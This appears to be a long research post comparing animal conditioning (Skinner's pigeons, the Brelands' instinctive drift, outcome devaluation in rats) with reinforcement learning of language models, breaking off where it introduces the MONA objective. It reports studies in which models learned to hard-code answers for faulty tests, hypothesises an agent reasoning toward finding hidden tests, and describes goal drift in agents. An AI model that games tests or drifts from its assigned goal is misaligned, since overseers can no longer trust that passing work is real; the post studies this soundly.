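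So Skinner seems to have been right that a reward can strengthen actions that did not produce it, but wrong about how long this lasts and about what his pigeons were doing. The effect probably narrows to the right action because a mouse sometimes performs that action without the irrelevant ones and still gets the dopamine, and sometimes performs only an irrelevant one and gets nothing. A trainer who wants to strengthen the right action therefore needs the learner's behaviour to vary and the reward to keep depending on that action.

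### Credit in a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a simple policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer gets a reward $R$, and training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The baseline $b$ is often the average reward for answers to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely, and the same factor, $R - b$, multiplies every term.

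If an answer scores above the baseline, the update therefore makes every token in it more likely, including those in an abandoned calculation or an irrelevant remark. The pigeon's reward mainly strengthens what the bird did in the few seconds before it, but this reward strengthens the first token of the answer as much as the last.

Over many answers, much of the misplaced credit cancels out. Suppose a model adds a pointless remark to 10% of its answers and is right equally often with or without it. Suppose also that a single number in the model controls how likely the remark is, on the scale (log-odds) that makes the arithmetic simplest. A rewarded answer with the remark then pushes this number up by 0.9 units, and a rewarded answer without it pushes the number down by 0.1. The average push is

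$$0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$$

The remark may become more or less common by chance, especially if training uses few answers, but it doesn't systematically spread. This roughly parallels the narrowing in the mice.

The effects cancel only if the remark is unrelated to reward. A behaviour that raises reward on some problems and doesn't lower it on the rest is strengthened overall, and training may not confine it to the problems where it helps.

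### Good answers with bad reasoning

The cancellation can also fail if the training answers don't come from the model's ordinary behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on examples in which it never cheated, and it still learned to cheat more.

They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems and tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass them all only by writing in a special case for the faulty one, which counted as a hack. The researchers first added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and with it the model hacked 28% of the time.

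They then built a training set without any hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a second model to filter out any remaining hacks. A check by hand caught two or three more, leaving 146 examples. Finally, they trained the model to reproduce these answers, including the reasoning, when given the problems without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

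The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking went down, as one would expect from training on honest answers. Removing it made such a difference that these honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. (One reader objected to the last comparison, because the ordinary training kept the instruction in and so partly taught the model to hack when told to.)

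The written reasoning suggests why. In it, the model mentioned the tests in half of the training examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to find the largest of three numbers, and the expected answer in a faulty test was 10 although one of the numbers was 30. The model reasoned that it should return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote a correct program. The program was accurately labelled "honest", but training also taught the reasoning that preceded it.

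A hypothetical example shows how filtering out hacks can leave much of this reasoning in the training data. Suppose 64 of 100 answers discuss the tests and 28 of those go on to hack. Removing the hacks leaves 72 answers, and half of them, 36, still discuss the tests. If the model normally discusses the tests in only 10% of its answers, training on this set pushes that rate toward 50%. A model that thinks more often about passing a faulty test has more chances to hack it.

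Another possible explanation is that the examples carried a hidden trace of the instruction, which could influence a model of the same type even through harmless-looking text. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before this training. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so a trace that affects only GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation.

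Alex Turner, who mentored the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter on the post distinguished between a written line of reasoning and the hidden computation that originally produced it. Training clearly makes the written reasoning more likely, and the experiment is good evidence of this. It is less clear that training strengthens the original computation, since the update moves toward whatever change most easily makes the model write the same words again. The experiment provides little evidence either way on that question.

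The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy chosen examples, rather than reinforcement learning. It covered only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues had not yet tested training on the programs alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. They say that their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They did show that an overseer can judge every final answer correctly and still get more of the behaviour she was screening out.

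### Smaller steps

One remedy is to judge smaller pieces, as in the proposal to mark single passages of a model's reasoning. If an overseer judges a 2,000-token answer in 100-token passages, a bad passage in a successful answer can get a low mark. Myopic training on approval judges each action separately, which removes the errors that come from spreading one final reward over a long series of actions.

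Within each passage, the formula still applies one factor to all 100 tokens. The overseer could divide the passages further, but a single word is rarely good or bad by itself, and eventually she can no longer tell what she is approving. She also has to decide whether the model's reasoning is part of the action. If she reads only the program, she rewards the reasoning behind it without seeing it, as happened with the perfect labels. If she reads the reasoning and marks down anything suspicious, she may teach the model to leave such thoughts out of its writing, which is why many safety researchers advise against training on the reasoning.

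This matters for the long plans that approval is supposed to prevent. A coding agent might submit a reasonable program after reasoning that the submission will help it find the hidden tests three steps later. If the overseer approves the program, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the code, even with a horizon of one step. If such reasoning makes no difference to approval, the effect should average out over many submissions, as it did for the pointless remark. But then training doesn't discourage the reasoning either, so a model that already plans this way could continue until the planning lowers its approval.

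## Why does trained behaviour drift back toward instinct?

Keller and Marian Breland studied under Skinner. In 1947 they opened Animal Behavior Enterprises, hoping to show that laboratory methods could train animals better and with less punishment, according to CattleDog Publishing. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays, fairs and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reported that the methods worked outside the laboratory but also failed in a puzzling way. Some animals learned a task, did it for food, and then gradually began doing other things that delayed the food or lost it altogether.

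The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but when they added the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When they then required two coins for each reward, the raccoon began rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box, sometimes for minutes. It did this more and more, even though it got no food for it, and the Brelands gave up the display.

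Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They ran eagerly back and forth at first, but over weeks or months pig after pig slowed down, because it would drop the coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier only strengthened the habit. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day.

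About a fifth of the chickens failed at a vending display. Each bird had to pull a loop to release a plastic capsule onto a slide, then peck the capsule off the end to a customer. The failing birds delivered a few capsules, then started dragging others into the cage and pounding them on the floor. They were not rewarded for this, but some did it with more than half their capsules. Other chickens played a kind of baseball from inside a cage, pulling a loop to swing a bat and running to a feeder when the ball hit the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball around the field and pecked at it, although they had never been able to reach it before.

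The Brelands wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before getting food, but more than half of them began to scratch at it vigorously. A bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day. Scratching did the least harm of the Brelands' cases, because the bird still got its food on time. They added a four-note tune and exhibited the act as a dancing chicken. They conceded that the scratching might be superstition in Skinner's sense, but didn't think superstition could explain the other cases.

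In each case, the new behaviour resembled the way the species gets or prepares its food. Pigs root, chickens scratch the ground and hammer at seed pods and insects, and a raccoon's rubbing may help to strip the shell from a crayfish. Breland and Breland called this pattern instinctive drift. They considered it especially damaging to conditioning theory because the animals worked harder for less food, even though a pig, for example, only had to drop the coin in the bank to be fed.

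These are case reports, not controlled experiments. The Brelands chose them "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures and give rough percentages at most, so we can't estimate from them how often training breaks down like this. We also can't separate the possible causes. The pigs may have rooted the coins because coins had come to signal food, or simply because pigs root at loose objects.

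### Skinner's reply

The Brelands blamed three hidden assumptions: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that species differences are insignificant, and that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well. Skinner quoted them in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, in a passage the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, and replied that "no reputable student of animal behavior" had ever taken such a position.

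Midgley (1997) explains that Skinner attributed both innate and learned behaviour to selection by consequences. Survival selects behaviour over many generations, and reinforcement selects it within one animal's life. On this view, the pig's rooting is a product of evolution that interferes with reinforcement. That description is reasonable, but the Brelands couldn't have used it to predict which of their displays would fail.

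In a 2001 interview quoted by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland (later Breland Bailey) said that biologists and anthropologists had welcomed the paper, but many behaviour analysts thought she and Keller were abandoning operant conditioning. Skinner "took it that way himself at first", though he and the couple later made up. She thought some of the misunderstanding came from Keller's outspokenness. She said they had meant only that people needed to look at other animals and see what those animals were doing. Their company went on using operant methods and trained over 15,000 animals in 47 years, which supports her account.

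### Pecks that cost the bird its food

A better explanation came from research on Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal regularly comes before something important, such as food, regardless of what the animal does. The animal begins to respond to the signal, as Pavlov's dogs did by salivating. Skinner thought such learning mainly concerned glands and internal organs, and his view has lasted. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) counts one item directly about Pavlovian conditioning among the 104 in the current outline for the field's certification exam. The review describes several experiments that contradict Skinner. The first two studied his own favourite response, the pigeon's peck at a lighted key.

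In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then gave a pigeon grain, whether or not it pecked. Of 70 birds, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pecking did not reliably appear when the grain came before the light or at unrelated times. Accidental reinforcement can't explain a bird's first peck, because food can strengthen pecking only after the bird has pecked. The procedure became known as autoshaping because the birds learned to peck without a trainer to shape them.

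In a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams, a key lit up for six seconds and then a pigeon received grain, unless it had pecked the key. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and only one later stopped. Other pigeons had first earned food by pecking. When the rule changed, they slowed down slightly but kept pecking over more than 1,000 trials. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, a dog called Vicki kept salivating at a signal for 800 trials, although salivating cancelled her food.

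Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether pigeons keep pecking a key because they don't notice that it loses them food. Each pigeon had two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the food. When it was white, food came equally often, whether or not the bird pecked. The birds behaved differently in the two kinds of trial, so they had learned something about the effect of pecking, but they still pecked the red key.

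The kind of peck depends on the reward. In *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers*, Jenkins and Moore (1973) filmed pigeons at high speed, measured how hard they struck the key, and asked judges to rate the movements. Hungry birds expecting grain pecked the key as if eating, while thirsty birds expecting water made drinking movements at it. In a rat experiment with similar results, which Lewon and Domjan describe, a lever slid into the cage for 15 seconds before each reward. Rats that got food licked and gnawed the lever, while those that got pleasurable brain stimulation mostly sniffed and pawed it.

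The type of signal also affects what the animal does. Rats approached a light that came before food, but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicker. A click may therefore suit animal trainers partly because it gives the animal nothing to chew or chase.

This suggests what went wrong with the pigs. Each time a pig earned food with its coins, the food rewarded the carrying, as the Brelands intended, but the pig also learned that coins predict food. It then treated the coins somewhat like food, rooting at them as pigs do. If this is right, correct rewards helped cause the problem, and more training would make it worse. It also explains why hunger didn't help, because a hungry pig reacts more strongly to anything that predicts food. Staddon and Simmelhag gave a related account, in which instinctive drift results from competition among behaviours that evolution has linked to a situation.

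### The conflict in numbers

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) models this competition using reinforcement learning. Its simplest case is the pigeon whose pecks cancel its food. Each time the key lights up, the bird gets a reward of 1 if it refrains from pecking and 0 if it pecks. From experience, it learns the value of refraining ($q_N$), the value of pecking ($q_G$) and the average reward per trial ($v$).

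An ordinary learner would compare $q_N$ with $q_G$ and nearly always refrain. Dayan and colleagues add an inborn pull toward pecking that grows with $v$, because a pigeon that expects food tends to peck. A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 sets how much control the pull has. The probability that the bird refrains is

$$p = \sigma\big(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_G) - \omega v]\big)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. The number $\mu$ sets how strongly the bird favours the option with the greater force behind it.

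After long training, $q_N$ is 1 and $q_G$ is 0. The average reward $v$ equals $p$, because the bird gets food exactly when it refrains. Suppose that $\mu$ is 5 and $\omega$ is 0.8. The learned push toward refraining is then $0.2 \times 1$, or 0.2. If the bird refrains on 38% of trials, the pull toward pecking is $0.8 \times 0.38$, or about 0.30. The pull wins by 0.10, which $\mu$ multiplies to 0.5, and $\sigma(-0.5)$ is about 0.38. The bird's behaviour therefore settles there. The same calculation with other weights gives these results:

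| Weight $\omega$ of the inborn pull | Push toward refraining | Pull toward pecking | Trials on which the bird refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 95% |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 38% |

In the last row, the bird has fully learned that refraining earns a reward of 1 and pecking earns 0, yet it still pecks on most trials. It doesn't peck every time because losing food lowers $v$, and the bird is less inclined to peck when it expects less food.

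Hunger might also change how often the bird refrains. If a hungrier bird values food twice as much, the push and the pull in the formula both double. With a weight of 0.2, where the push is stronger, the bird refrains even more often, on over 99% of trials. With a weight of 0.8, it refrains on 34% of trials instead of 38%, which resembles what the Brelands saw in their pigs.

Dayan and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate the effect, not by estimating them from real birds, and they acknowledge that they had to specify many details with little data. The model shows that a conflict of this kind could produce the misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish that pigeons work this way.

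These equations alone also don't explain why the pigs worked well for weeks before they drifted, because in the model the pull begins as soon as the bird expects food. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from a change in how the animal controls its learned behaviour. Early in training, it considers what each action will lead to, including what it would lose by misbehaving. With practice, it comes to rely on habit, choosing actions by their stored values without looking ahead, and the inborn pull can compete with a habit more easily. They proposed testing this by disabling the brain areas that support one kind of control or the other.

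The size of the effect in pigeons is also in dispute. A later study by Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had found in 1969. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that the two studies happened to use birds that respond differently to signals. Some rats approach a signal for food and engage with it, while others go to where the food will arrive, and pigeons may differ in the same way. Lesaint and colleagues built a model that combines planning with an attraction to signals. They reproduced the general pattern of the 1969 results by giving attraction a high weight, and that of the later results by giving it a low weight.

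The model's parameters were set by hand, so a good match is only modest evidence. Also, a peck turned off the light at once in the original experiment, whereas in the later one the light stayed on for a fixed time.

The same kind of pull may affect longer sequences of behaviour. Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent walking to food through a grid of 96 squares. Elsewhere in the grid was a light that had earlier been followed by food. When the inborn pull had a moderate weight, the light drew the agent off its route from only some starting points. When the weight was high, the agent went to the light first from almost anywhere.

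Animals sometimes make similar mistakes when trying to reach food. Dayan and colleagues cite Wolfgang Köhler's dogs, which had to go around a fence to get to food. The dogs did this when released far enough away, but when released close to the food, they ran straight at it and got stuck behind the fence. In another experiment, chicks could get food only by running away from it, and they couldn't learn to do so.

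### A failure that benefits no one

The pig's trainer rewarded the right thing, giving food only after the coins were in the bank and nothing extra for rooting them. Rooting differs from reward hacking because it loses the pig food that its trainer would happily have given it. Fido, the imaginary dog, instead gains biscuits by pacing, which his owner didn't mean to reward.

The pig also isn't using a method the trainer dislikes to get the outcome it wants, because it goes hungry. A roofer who repaints a damp ceiling still gets paid. This doesn't mean the pig has stopped wanting food. In Dayan and colleagues' account, the inborn system can have exactly the same goal as the learned one, but it has only a small, rigid set of actions for reaching it, mostly approaching things and trying to eat them.

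Superstitious reinforcement may have contributed in some cases. A coin that a pig had rooted usually reached the bank eventually, and the food that followed could have strengthened the rooting as well as the carrying. But this can't fully explain the pigeons that pecked from the start under the cancelling rule, since food never followed a peck at the lit key.

Approval reward might not have helped. Suppose the trainer had watched each trip and given the pig a little food whenever it carried a coin cleanly. Each bout of rooting would have led sooner to a missed reward, which might have discouraged it. But food would also have followed the coin more often, which might have strengthened the urge to root. Lewon and Domjan point out that operant training always rewards a response in some situation, so the animal can always learn that the situation predicts the reward. Better judgement by the trainer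 doesn't remove this kind of learning.

A shorter optimization horizon doesn't solve the problem either. In the pigeon model, each choice already affects only the reward on that trial, and the bird still pecks. It isn't giving up food now to get more later, so a shorter horizon takes away nothing that drives the pecking. (A language model also starts reward training with habits, but the policy-gradient formula has no term like the inborn pull, and it tends to weaken a habit that reliably lowers reward.)

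Changing the task or the surroundings did help the animals. The Brelands put the cage back around the baseball field. Lesaint and colleagues note that pigeons unable to stop pecking could shift their pecks to a second key, where pecking did no harm. The University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences* describes how many of the Brelands' exhibits used the instinct as the act itself. For instance, a duck dabbling for food across guitar strings appeared to be playing the guitar.

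## How can we tell whether a trained animal is still pursuing the outcome?

In instinctive drift, a hungry pig does things that lose it food, but an animal can also keep working for food it no longer wants. We can't tell whether a rat is pursuing a food pellet just by watching it press a lever. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat does it to get the pellet, and a habit if the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of what the pellet is now worth to the rat. AI developers have the same difficulty with trained models, because models with different aims can earn identical rewards.

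The standard test is outcome devaluation. Researchers train an animal to press a lever for a food, make the food unwanted while the lever is out of reach, and then return the lever without giving any food. If the animal presses less from the start, it was acting partly on what it knew about the food.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. The foods were sugar and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The researchers then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When the lever was returned, the experimental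 group pressed it less than the control group did.

Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food, so neither experience can explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson also confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Leaving the food out of the test was just as important. If pressing had still produced pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and it would have pressed less even if pressing were a habit.

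Researchers can also devalue a food without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice worked for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Each mouse could drink that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour for 45 minutes before the other. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

Adams reported in 1982 that, after extended training, rats can keep pressing a lever for a food they would refuse to eat. Several other groups have since found the same thing.

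### One rat and one lever

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the two kinds of behaviour come from two ways of working out what an action is worth. Suppose pressing a lever drops a pellet into a tray, and the rat must then go to the tray to eat it. Eating the pellet is worth 1, and visiting an empty tray is worth 0.

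A caching learner stores one number, $Q$, for each action in each situation. After each action, it moves the number part of the way toward a target:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(\text{target} - Q)$$

The target for visiting the full tray is 1, the value of eating. Pressing earns no food by itself, so its target is the stored value of the next step, visiting the full tray. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and both values start at 0, the first pellet raises the value of visiting the full tray to 0.5 and leaves pressing at 0. Pressing rises to 0.25 on the second trial and 0.5 on the third. Eventually both values are close to 1, but the learner has no record that the 1 came from a pellet.

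A tree-search learner instead remembers what leads to what, and calculates values when it needs them:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the learned probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. The calculation follows each branch to its end and uses the current value of the outcome there. For our rat, pressing leads to a full tray, visiting the tray leads to a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1 too.

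The rat then learns, while away from the lever, that the pellets make it ill, so their value drops to 0. We assume the rat chooses between pressing the lever and visiting the empty tray with probabilities proportional to $e^{3Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value.

| Learner | Value of pressing before devaluation | Value of pressing after devaluation | Chance of pressing before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
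| Caching | 1 | 1 | 95%, then 95% |
| Tree search | 1 | 0 | 95%, then 50% |

The caching rat would have to press and eat again before its behaviour changed. With the same learning rate, the first bad pellet lowers the value of visiting the full tray to 0.5 but leaves the value of pressing at 1. The value of pressing falls only on the second trial, to 0.75.

An animal can therefore carry out a plan from habit, without considering where the plan leads. The caching rat presses because food once followed a step later, though it no longer looks ahead to the food. Similarly, a coding agent trained with a long horizon could keep using an early exploit that once led to reward, even if nothing in the agent now represents that reward. A learner that has stopped pursuing an outcome may still do what training on that outcome taught it.

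With a horizon of one step, the target for pressing would be its immediate reward, which is 0, so the caching rat would never learn to press. An overseer who understood the dispenser could reward the press directly, as in MONA. If the pellets later became worthless, she would have to notice and change her ratings, because the stored value of pressing would depend on her forecast.

The devaluation test can show that an animal's behaviour depends on an outcome's current worth, but passing it doesn't prove that the animal plans by searching a tree of possible actions and outcomes. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that a learner can also pass by storing which situations it expects to reach separately from what each is worth. A rat that learns this way has stored "pressing ends in a pellet", so it stops valuing the press as soon as pellets lose their value. But if the lever were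 rewired so that pressing led to something else, the rat's stored prediction would be out of date.

### When does an action become a habit?

In the model, the brain uses whichever system gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact immediately affects every value that depends on it, but each step of the search adds some error. Stored values take longer to learn and are easy to look up. In Daw and colleagues' simulations, tree search controlled lever pressing early in training and stored values controlled it later. Tree search kept control of visits to the tray, which need one less step of search, and of pressing in a task with two actions and two foods, where the animal had less experience of each.

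Rats show roughly this pattern, though the evidence about visits to the tray is weaker. Evidence from brain damage separately supports the existence of two systems. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. The simulations were designed to explain the general pattern and don't predict how often a rat will press.

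The schedule of rewards matters as well as the amount of training. Several attempts to find a devaluation effect in rats failed before 1981. Perez and Dickinson explain that those experiments used interval schedules, in which food becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. The successful experiment used a ratio schedule, in which each press has a fixed chance of producing food.

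The two schedules give a rat very different evidence about how its pressing affects the amount of food it gets. On a ratio schedule where each press has a 1 in 20 chance of earning a pellet, a rat that presses 10 times a minute earns an average of 0.5 pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times earns 2. On an interval schedule, a new pellet might become available an average of one minute after the last one was collected. If the rat presses at random moments, 10 presses a minute earn about 0.91 pellets a minute and 40 earn about 0.98, so pressing four times as often earns only 7% more food.

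In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules so that rats on each had the same chance of food per press. Devaluing the food reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule, and the same happened when they matched the rate of food instead. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that habits depend less on the amount of training than on whether the animal still experiences a link between how much it works and how much food it gets. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed more or less.

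This also explains some exceptions. When food becomes available at regular intervals, animals pause after eating and speed up as the next pellet comes due, so their rate of pressing keeps varying. One study found that mice on such a schedule stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, but mice on a random interval schedule did not. Rats that could choose between two levers with different foods also stayed sensitive on interval schedules, even when only one lever was present in the test.

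Devaluation tests whether an animal acts on the value of the food. A related test, contingency degradation, tests whether it notices that food no longer depends on what it does. In an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, each press had a 5% chance of producing food. They then added free food, with a 5% chance of delivery in each second without a press. Rats pressed less if the free food was the same as the food they earned than if it was different. Comparing the two foods controls for the time rats spend eating free food, which could reduce pressing by itself.

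Goal-directed behaviour and habit may also operate at the same time. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats in the 1983 experiment still pressed about as much as the interval-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson infer that the two influences add together, and that devaluation removes only the goal-directed part. In the 2005 model, by contrast, one system controls each choice. If the influences add, we should expect a partial fall in pressing from many animals, and whether an animal is still pursuing the outcome may have no yes-or-no answer.

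An animal can also fail the devaluation test for reasons other than habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats were insensitive to devaluation after 2 and 8 sessions of training, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. When the rats could choose between the lever they knew and an unfamiliar one, the most experienced group reliably chose the familiar lever, but the beginners did not. The beginners probably hadn't yet learned exactly which action produced the food. Their insensitivity is also hard to reconcile with the 2005 model, in which tree search has the advantage from early on. In other cases, an animal may keep working for a devalued food until it has tasted it.

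### People are harder to turn into creatures of habit

If repetition reliably produced habits, they should be easy to produce in people, who will press buttons thousands of times for a small payment. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported producing habits in a study of 31 volunteers who worked for snacks. Devaluing a snack reduced responding less in those who had trained for three days than in those who had trained for one.

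*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Pedal presses for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. The two groups did not differ significantly in how selectively they stopped.

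A similar experiment with unpleasant noises compared 4, 48 and 96 practice trials per signal and found no steady increase in habit with more practice. In another, 43 people earned coins by pressing the right key for each symbol, until a "stock market crash" made some of the coins worthless. They adjusted just as well for symbols they had practised 160 times as for those practised 32 times.

De Wit and colleagues also repeated the snack experiment twice. In New York, 64 people worked for M&Ms and Fritos, then ate as much of one snack as they wanted. Those trained for one day had pressed 1,897 times on average and those trained for three days 8,642 times, yet both groups reduced their pressing for the snack they had just eaten by similar amounts. The Amsterdam repeat also failed to produce habits.

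Later work has had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game that people played in daily life, and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. But the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in about an hour, but had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another.

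Repetition may build habits that people can override when they are paying attention, which would explain why laboratory tests so often fail to detect them. Or the training may have been too short to form habits. Either way, we can't infer from thousands of rewarded repetitions that a person has stopped thinking about the outcome, and it would be risky to assume that an AI system that can plan has done so.

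### How far back can a reward reach?

In 1992, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food that arrived 16, 32 or 64 seconds after each press. Longer delays made learning harder. Perez and Dickinson explain this with a model in which a rat compares its presses and pellets in stretches of 20 seconds. With a 16-second delay, only presses in the first four seconds of a stretch fall in the same stretch as their food. With a delay of 32 or 64 seconds, none do, so the rat gets much less evidence that pressing works. The 20-second length was chosen mainly for convenience and isn't a measured limit on a rat's memory.

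Delaying a reward affects what a rat learns as well as how fast it learns. Urcelay and Jonkman found in 2019 that rats trained without a delay between press and food pressed less once the food was devalued, while rats trained with a 20-second delay did not. A late reward can thus maintain an action even when the rat isn't acting to get it.

A trainer who wants an animal to ignore later rewards can separate them from the action, or use a marker to tie the food to one moment. But she can't set the animal's horizon to zero, because it has its own memory and its own way of connecting events, and these vary with the task. Engineers have an advantage here because they can set a training algorithm's discount factor to exactly zero. Failures caused by an animal's interest in later rewards therefore need not recur in myopic training, although a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that the trained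 model's cognition will be myopic.

### Devaluation tests for AI systems

Researchers have long used simple artificial learners to model how animals respond to devaluation. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, for example, simulates a rat that gets a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then visiting the food tray, until poison changes the food's value to −1. Such simulations test theories of habit, but their designers build in the planning and habit systems, so they provide little evidence about what a language model learns.

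*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to run the test on a language-model agent. One copy of the agent would train briefly on which responses earn which rewards, and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, by telling the agent it has no value or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment, and a search of recent preprints found no completed devaluation test on a language model.

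*Technical Report* (2025), a related study of goal drift, had language-model agents work on an instrumental goal for a period before returning to their assigned goal. The longer that period lasted, the further their actions and the goals they stated at the end departed from the assigned goal. In the simplest version of the experiment, the agents that drifted mostly stated a mixture of the two goals. This looks a little like overtraining, but the change came from a long conversation rather than reward training, so it may not involve the same mechanism.

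*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent still behaves as if it had the same goal when the layout of a grid world changes but the task stays equally difficult. It also looks for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, before and after the model reasons. According to the study, an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, much like the inexperienced rats.

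A devaluation test on a language model would have further problems. Telling the model that an outcome is worthless may show only that it can follow instructions, or that it has read about such experiments. Setting the reward to zero may leave the model unchanged. In the simple policy-gradient method, if the reward $R$ is zero for every answer in a batch and the baseline $b$ is the batch average, then $R - b$ is zero and the model doesn't update. A rat learns that the food is bad by eating it, and a model needs some comparable way to learn that the outcome has lost its value.

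If the model keeps responding, the experimenters still have to find out why. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing two explanations. If the model has a strong habit, the problem should appear only after long training, the model should still contain accurate information about which response earns which outcome, and switching off the internal pathway from cue to response should restore its sensitivity to the outcome. If the model is bad at using information about outcomes, the problem should appear after brief training too, that information should be poor, and switching off the pathway shouldn't restore sensitivity. Researchers can make the last comparison only if they can find separate parts of the model for planning and habit.

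A learner trained on approval has at least two outcomes that could be devalued, the distant result and the approval itself. Suppose the roofer learns that the house will be demolished next month, but the surveyor will still inspect and pay for each stage. If his work on hidden parts of the roof gets worse, he probably cared about keeping the house dry. If it stays the same, he may be working for the surveyor's approval or out of habit. Guaranteeing his pay whatever the surveyor thinks could test which. An AI developer would likewise need to vary the value of the two outcomes separately. If a model's behaviour changed when only the distant result lost its value, that would be evidence that the model was pursuing that result, even if training had never rewarded it for doing so.

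## Does training on approval one step at a time stop multi-step reward hacking?

No one seems to have run a devaluation test on a model trained with approval, but researchers at Google DeepMind have run simpler comparisons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which they trained the same kind of learner twice on the same rewards, once with a long horizon and once with a horizon of one step. The learner developed multi-step reward hacking in all three experiments with the long horizon, and in none with the one-step horizon. All three tasks were small, and two of them had only two steps.

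### The MONA objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ should choose the action $a$ in state $s_i$ with the highest expected return up to the last step $T$:

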